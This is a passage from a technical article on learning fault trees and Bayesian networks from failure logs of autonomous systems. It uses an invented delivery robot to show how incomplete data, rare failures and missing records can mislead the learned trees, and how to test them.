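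Weast goes further and argues from masking that a sensing error with no effect on safety should not count as a failure. Leaving out such errors makes sense for calculating a collision rate but would be a mistake for learning a fault tree, because the 182 harmless camera misses are the evidence that the invented robot collides only when both sensors miss. Logging every miss and applying the masking afterwards is safer, especially because the masking changes with traffic and speed.

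An error can also make a later component more likely to fail without guaranteeing it, which AND and OR gates cannot express. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) gives the driving software one failure rate when perception works and a higher one when it does not. In some simulations these rates are 10⁻⁶ and 0.001. With those values, the two cases contribute equally to accidents if perception fails once in 1,000 times, and most accidents follow a correct detection if it fails less often.

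### Fault trees as Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can. It is a diagram of variables linked by arrows, with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. To convert a fault tree, engineers turn each event into a variable and each gate into a table of zeros and ones. They can then add causes that make an event more likely without making it certain:

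```
Fog ──┬─> Camera misses ──┐
      └─> Lidar misses ───┴─> Both miss ──┐
                  Planner reacts late ────┴─> Robot does not stop
```

In the invented robot's network, the camera's probability of failure is 24 per cent in fog and 0.84 per cent without it. If the planner is equally reliable in all weather, the robot fails to stop in 365 of every 10,000 encounters in fog and about 5 of every 10,000 otherwise. The network can also be used to infer the conditions behind a failure. If the robot has failed to stop, the probability that there was fog rises from 5 per cent to 79 per cent.

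Converting a fault tree to a network adds no information by itself. In *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Dai and Kantarci (2025) built a collision fault tree with 29 basic events and assigned them random failure rates totaling 100 failures per billion hours. The tree and the network both gave a collision probability of 0.001 over 10,000 hours, which confirms only that the conversion was correct. Dai and Kantarci conclude that perception contributes most to the risk, with 46 of the 100 failures. Because the random rates are all similar and eight of the tree's 18 single points of failure are in perception, this ranking reflects how finely they divided each subsystem and is not evidence about real cars.

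A second network, from Dai (2025), *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, models failures of object detection. It is based partly on data, combining results from a lidar detector on a public driving dataset with published values and expert judgement. Weather and occlusion (the degree to which something hides an object) each have four states. Both also influence whether the detector misses an object, so the network includes a common cause that the original tree left out.

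When detection fails, the probability that occlusion is present rises from 49.5 to 58.7 per cent, and the probability of adverse weather rises from 37.8 to 45.8 per cent. Dai mistakenly describes the higher figures as the contributions of occlusion and weather to failures. Occlusion would be present in about half of failures even if it had no effect on detection.

The figures also cast doubt on the tree's assumption that occlusion alone is enough to cause a failure. Under that assumption, Bayes' rule gives an overall probability of detection failure of 0.495 / 0.587, or 84 per cent, which is too high for any usable detector. The OR gate treats every partly hidden object as missed. A table could instead give a separate miss probability for each degree of occlusion. Dai acknowledges that expert estimates make the network subjective and that its tables grow quickly as engineers add states and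 links.

Bayesian networks can also update the risk estimate while a vehicle is driving. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for a car that parks itself. The method starts from a fault tree for hitting a pedestrian and links its events to measurable conditions such as rain, visibility, light and speed. The car enters the current conditions into the network, which returns a score for how far to trust the car's object detector. Experts set the initial probability tables, and test or simulation data can later refine them. The invented robot's log could already supply such a table for fog, and the robot could slow down when its expected failure rate rises from 5 to 365 per 10,000 encounters.

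## Gaps and errors in the records, and how to test a learned tree

Researchers have mostly tested the learning algorithms on clean, complete tables. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues list five assumptions that FT-MOEA, their evolutionary search, makes about its data. The invented delivery robot's records could break every one of them:

| Assumption | Meaning | How the robot's records could break it |
|---|---|---|
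| Labelled | every row gives the state of each basic event and of the top event | nobody reviewed the video, so a missed obstacle has no entry |
| Binary | every entry is a yes or a no | the camera reports an obstacle, but late |
| Monotone | a further failure never turns a system failure into a success | a lidar fault makes the robot halt before a late planner can do harm |
| Complete | every combination of basic events occurs | the planner is never late in the same encounter as a sensor miss |
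| Noise-free | the table has no errors, so the same combination always has the same outcome | a reviewer overlooks a lidar miss |

Engineers can deal with some of this when they prepare the table. Niloofar and Lazarova-Molnar give a component with more than two states one fewer yes-or-no column than it has states. A camera that reports obstacles on time, late or never would get two columns, "late" and "never". No encounter can have a yes in both, so a table with these columns can never contain every combination.

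AND and OR gates alone cannot represent a non-monotone system, in which one failure can cancel another. Linard and colleagues note that their algorithm could also use NOT gates. With three basic events, that raises the number of possible structure functions from 18 to 254, so the algorithm needs more data to choose between them.

### Combinations that never occur

FT-MOEA's test data were complete because Jimenez-Roa and colleagues gave every basic event a 50 per cent chance of having failed in each row. In their container seal example, the seal fails if two particular events occur together or if all four events in any of three sets do. Each of the 128 possible combinations of states for the seal's seven basic events appeared about 2,000 times in 250,000 rows. With these probabilities, the seal fails in about a third of all rows.

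Jimenez-Roa and colleagues analysed the same seal in their comparison of fault trees and decision trees, giving each event a probability of one in 1,000. The seal then fails about once in a million cases, and the four-event combinations account for about three failures in a trillion cases. A log of ten million rows would contain about ten failures, almost certainly all from the two-event combination. An algorithm could learn a tree from that log that predicts every row correctly but lacks three of the four minimal cut sets. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues call complete data for complex engineering systems "virtually impossible".

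The invented robot has a much simpler tree, but its records have the same kind of gap. In its 9,500 encounters without fog, the camera missed 80 obstacles and the lidar missed 25, but they never missed the same obstacle. Suppose all five late planner reactions also happened in clear weather. An algorithm that learned only from these encounters would return a tree with a late planner reaction as its only basic event. On the clear-weather data, that tree would have no prediction error and its cut set would match exactly. However, it would omit {C, L}, the cut set behind 18 of the 23 failures in the full log. In the foggier coastal town, it would predict five failures per 10,000 encounters, while the engineers expect 77.

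A preference for small trees makes this outcome more likely. FT-MOEA reliably dropped irrelevant columns from the spacecraft propulsion data, and the robot's camera and lidar columns look just as irrelevant in clear weather. If the sensors fail independently in clear weather, the engineers would need about 135,000 clear-weather encounters, 14 times as many as they have, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one joint miss. The classifier that Niloofar and Lazarova-Molnar use for unseen combinations would not help. The robot stopped in every clear-weather encounter in which the planner was on time, so the classifier would predict that it also stops when both sensors miss.

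Incomplete data can also make cut sets too large. Suppose the planner had been late only in encounters where the camera also missed the obstacle. The failure patterns would be {P, C} and {C, L}, and the learned tree would be "C AND (P OR L)". A camera miss would appear necessary for every failure, and the planner would no longer look like a single point of failure.

Niloofar and Lazarova-Molnar tested their original method, without the classifier, with different amounts of data from the simulated multiprocessor computer and railway control centre. These are the average results:

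| Data available | Computer: true cut sets found | Computer: estimated unavailability, as share of true value | Railway: true cut sets found | Railway: estimated unavailability, as share of true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 0.005% | 13% | 3% |
| 30% | 26% | 79% | 33% | 38% |
| 50% | 40% | 100% | 48% | 64% |
| 70% | 66% | 100% | 65% | 77% |
| 90% | 92% | 100% | 78% | 89% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

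The tree learned from half of the computer's data gave the correct unavailability but lacked 60 per cent of the cut sets. A learned tree can therefore match a system's unavailability while omitting most of the ways the system can fail. With a tenth of the railway system's data, the original method put unavailability about 40 times too low, while the version with the classifier put it more than 200,000 times too high.

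### Failures that leave no record

Some records are missing because of the failure they should describe. Verkuil and colleagues found that roughly 90 per cent of the domestic heaters in their data lacked at least one daily reading over five years. Some readings were lost in the network, and others were missing because the heater had failed.

A few such gaps can matter more than many random ones. If collisions cut the power to the invented robot's recorder in eight of its 23 failures, the log would lose only 0.08 per cent of its rows but 35 per cent of its failures. If the five late planner reactions were among those eight, the learned tree would omit the robot's only single point of failure.

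Niloofar and Lazarova-Molnar warn that deleting incomplete rows can bias the estimates and leave a sample that no longer represents the system. For example, reviewers of the robot's video might often be unable to tell what the camera should have seen in fog, and deleting those rows would remove the joint misses. Filling in the missing entries can also lead to errors in the tree. In the railway simulation, the regression filled in 96 per cent of them correctly, but with 15 per cent of values missing, the method recovered only 57 per cent of the true cut sets.

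That test deleted values at random, and random gaps are easier to handle. When failures cause the gaps, the surviving rows may differ from the lost ones, so any formula fitted to the surviving rows is unreliable. The robot's engineers could instead calculate a range by counting every unexplained gap first as a success and then as a failure. With eight gaps, the range is 15 to 23 failures per 10,000 encounters.

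### Inconsistent reports, single causes and rare failures

Logs from different sites may reflect different operating rules. Suppose half of the robot's joint misses happened at a site where supervisors stop the robot by hand whenever there is fog. In the combined table, nine joint misses end in failure and nine in a safe stop. An algorithm that derives cut sets from the failures still finds {C, L}, but a decision tree that predicts the majority outcome has no majority to use. The engineers could avoid this by recording who stopped the robot and treating the outcomes of the nine manually stopped encounters as unknown.

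Many incident records also give only one cause for each failure. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) covers a fleet of 96 robots that collected 9,834 episodes. It reports 30 fault incidents on 22 robots, sorted by initiating cause: 19 compute or network faults, nine hardware faults and two cases of a robot that was not ready. This sorting is useful for repairs, but a table with one cause per incident can only produce an OR gate, because if two faults had to coincide, one of them would be missing from the record.

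Thirty incidents are also too few to show every cause. A cause responsible for one incident in twenty would be missing from a set of 30 about a fifth of the time.

Because failures are rare, some methods rebalance the data before learning. Niloofar and Lazarova-Molnar repeat the failure rows when they train their classifier. Repeating rows adds no new combinations, and it magnifies errors. To balance the invented robot's table, the engineers would have to count each failure 434 times. Suppose a reviewer overlooked the lidar miss in one of the 18 joint misses, so the row shows a failure with only a camera miss. The original table would have one such failure against 182 camera-only misses that ended safely, but the balanced table would have 434 against 182, making the camera look like a single point of failure.

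### Filling the gaps with trials, injected faults and simulation

Targeted trials can supply the missing combinations. In the trial with soft obstacles and covered sensors, the robot's engineers could also delay the planner's command. One run of each combination would be enough if its outcome were always the same. If the outcome can vary, the failure probability could still be as high as 10 per cent after 30 runs without a failure. Running each of the eight combinations 30 times takes 240 runs, which is feasible. With ten basic events, the same plan takes 30,720 runs. Testing only the 45 pairs would take 1,350 runs but would miss any cut set of three or more events.

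Fault injection takes less effort because software creates the fault. *Representative Dataset Generation Framework for AI-based Failure Analysis during real-time Validation* (2026) describes tests of automotive software in which engineers injected faults such as stuck signals and delays, sometimes both at once. The engineers know which faults they injected, so the data are labeled. Ordinary test reports are less helpful because correctly identifying causes from the written logs required the tester's expertise.

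Deleting an obstacle from the output of the robot's detector affects the planner the same way a real miss does, so injecting such faults is well suited to finding gates. But the engineers should keep injected runs out of the frequency counts.

Simulation can produce many examples of rare combinations. Even without fog, the invented robot's simulator would produce about 22 joint misses in a million encounters. That is enough to learn the AND gate, although joint misses would be about 80 times rarer than in the trial.

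### Letting data revise an expert's tree

An expert's tree can contain combinations that the records lack. Linard and colleagues tested a version of the evolutionary algorithm that keeps the expert's upper gates as a fixed skeleton, so it also preserves any mistakes in them. They suggest that engineers could use it to refine an existing tree or check a handmade one against measurements.

FT-MOEA can start from a given tree and change any part of it. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues started it from a tree that already predicted all the propulsion data correctly. By about the 30th generation, the search had found a smaller, equally accurate tree, but it took longer than a search from the usual starting trees.

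This freedom is risky when the data are incomplete. If the search started from the invented robot's design-time tree and used only clear-weather records, it would compare a tree of size 5 with the planner-only tree of size 2. Both fit perfectly, so it would delete the sensors. The engineers therefore need a rule that distinguishes a branch the data contradict from one they never tested:

| Combination in the expert's tree? | In the records | Reasonable response |
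|---|---|---|
| yes | it occurred and the system failed | keep it |
| yes | it occurred and the system survived | check the labels, then consider removing it |
| yes | it never occurred | keep it, mark it as untested and plan a trial |
| no | it occurred and the system failed | look for a missing event or a wrong label, then consider adding it |

Under this rule, {C, L} stays in the tree. Its frequency in clear weather is still uncertain, because 9,500 encounters without a joint miss are compatible with a rate of up to 3.2 per 10,000.

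Experts can also supply probabilities for the untested parts. *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks* (2019) describes a method in which experts give a probability range for one event, then compare events in pairs to estimate the others. In an example with four events, the range was 1 to 5 per cent, and the calculated probability of the event above them in the tree was 8.8 per cent. This rose to 9.7 per cent when only the comparisons with the event that had been given a range were kept. The method then updates the probabilities from records, even if the records cover only some of the events in the tree. This would suit a robot whose bumper registers a collision when nobody knows which sensors missed the obstacle.

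The result depends on which experts the engineers ask. Jungmann and Lazarova-Molnar (2025) point out that expert statements can differ widely and can be ambiguous, incomplete or wrong. They argue against giving all statements equal weight when combining them with data. Past accuracy would be a better basis for choosing the weights than seniority.

### Trees drafted by language models

A language model can write a first draft of a fault tree in minutes. In *FTA generation using GenAI with an Autonomy sensor Usecase*, Shetiya, Garikapati and Sohoni (2024) asked three chatbots for a fault tree of a lidar in a self-driving car. Gemini first returned links to existing research and then a generic tree that did not mention lidar. ChatGPT drew an unreadable picture, and after a revised prompt it produced gates but still no usable tree. Perplexity did better and redrew its tree with gates on request.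 This was an early demonstration of prompting, and its results are weak evidence about current models.

In *JFTA-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used language models to draft trees on a larger scale. Experts wrote fault trees for three scenarios in a text format. Using these as examples, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted trees for the other 123, and experts reviewed the drafts. The finished trees have 140 nodes on average and cover 24 fields, including aerospace and energy.

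The benchmark itself measures how well a model diagnoses a fault when it already has the tree. The model questions a simulated user, who gives vague answers and at some point corrects an earlier statement. It succeeds only if it finds exactly the right set of faults. On a subset of 372 cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 53.8 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 53.0 per cent and GPT-5 in 50.3 per cent. These rates are too close to rank the models. The most common errors were in planning, such as asking about a fault the user had already described. All the tested models date from 2025.

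These scores do not show whether a model can draft a correct tree. Wang and colleagues also had no trees from real production lines, because companies keep them confidential. Expert reviewers can catch a wrong gate more easily than a missing branch, which they would have to think of themselves. For the invented robot, engineers could treat a model's draft like an expert's tree and apply the rule in the table above. A draft that included fog or a shared power supply as a common cause would be useful even if its gates were wrong.

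### Testing a learned tree

The usual check is to learn the tree from part of the records and test it on the rest. Linard and colleagues used 80 per cent of their industrial nozzle data for learning and 20 per cent for testing. If the robot's engineers held out a random fifth of their encounters, the test set would contain only four or five failures. About one time in three, the test set would contain no late planner reaction, so a tree without the planner would get a perfect score.

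A random split also puts encounters from the same foggy morning in both the training and test data, which makes the test too easy. Holding out whole days, routes or types of weather makes it stricter. If the engineers learned a tree from clear weather and tested it in fog, the planner-only tree would predict none of the 18 joint misses. It would still be 96.4 per cent accurate on the 500 foggy encounters, so the engineers should count missed failures and false alarms separately.

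**Stability under resampling.** The engineers can draw 10,000 rows at random from their table, allowing repeats, learn a new tree from them, and repeat the process many times. They should compare the trees' minimal cut sets rather than their shapes. The five planner failures would all be absent from fewer than 1 per cent of the samples, whereas a cut set that rests on a single row would be missing from 37 per cent of the trees. The engineers would have to check the recording to find out whether that row is an error or a genuine rare failure.

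Verkuil and colleagues warn that some of their weaker heater trees may have been learned from noise. Resampling could help identify those trees, but it cannot reveal a combination that never occurred. Every sample from the robot's clear-weather encounters would produce a tree without {C, L}, so the wrong tree would look extremely stable.

**Comparing the learned tree with a hand-drawn one** can expose such an omission. The robot's design-time tree contains {C, L} and the clear-weather tree does not, which would prompt the engineers to check whether the combination had ever occurred. Agreement between the two trees is weaker evidence if the same people drew one and chose the columns and cut-offs for the other, because they may have left the same condition out of both.

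**Expert review.** Jimenez-Roa and colleagues list reliance on expert judgement as a limitation of fault trees because it makes validation subjective and prone to error. Reviewers may also find a plausible explanation for almost any gate. Engineers could test for this by showing reviewers the learned tree mixed with copies that have a gate swapped or a branch removed. If the reviewers approved the altered copies too, their approval of the original would be weak evidence that it is correct.

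**Prediction of later failures.** The strongest test is to fix the tree and its frequencies, then compare them with new records from the same software version. A failure in which no cut set occurred shows that the tree lacks a cause or that a label is wrong. If fog is as common as it was in the trial, testing the planner-only tree on about 1,700 encounters would give a 95 per cent chance of finding such a failure. If a missing cut set causes one failure in 100,000 encounters, the same chance of finding one requires 300,000 encounters. The engineers should also look for cut sets that occurred without a failure, because these may mean that an OR gate should be an AND gate.

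### The search for a tree from a real autonomous system

Nobody appears to have published a fault tree learned from the logs of a real AI-enabled autonomous system. The heater trees were learned from real field data, but on a conventional machine. For the Italian trains, engineers drew the gates themselves and used the logs only for timing.

The closest work sorts failures into categories. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) uses raw recordings from robots and vehicles, without predefined labels. The method infers a text description of each failure and groups the descriptions into recurring types. Developers can use these types to decide which data to collect next and to monitor for failures during operation, and the researchers report measurable safety benefits from both.

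Such categories could help engineers choose the columns of a failure record table, which is slow to do by hand. To learn the fault tree's gates, which the categories do not provide, an algorithm would also need records of encounters that ended safely.
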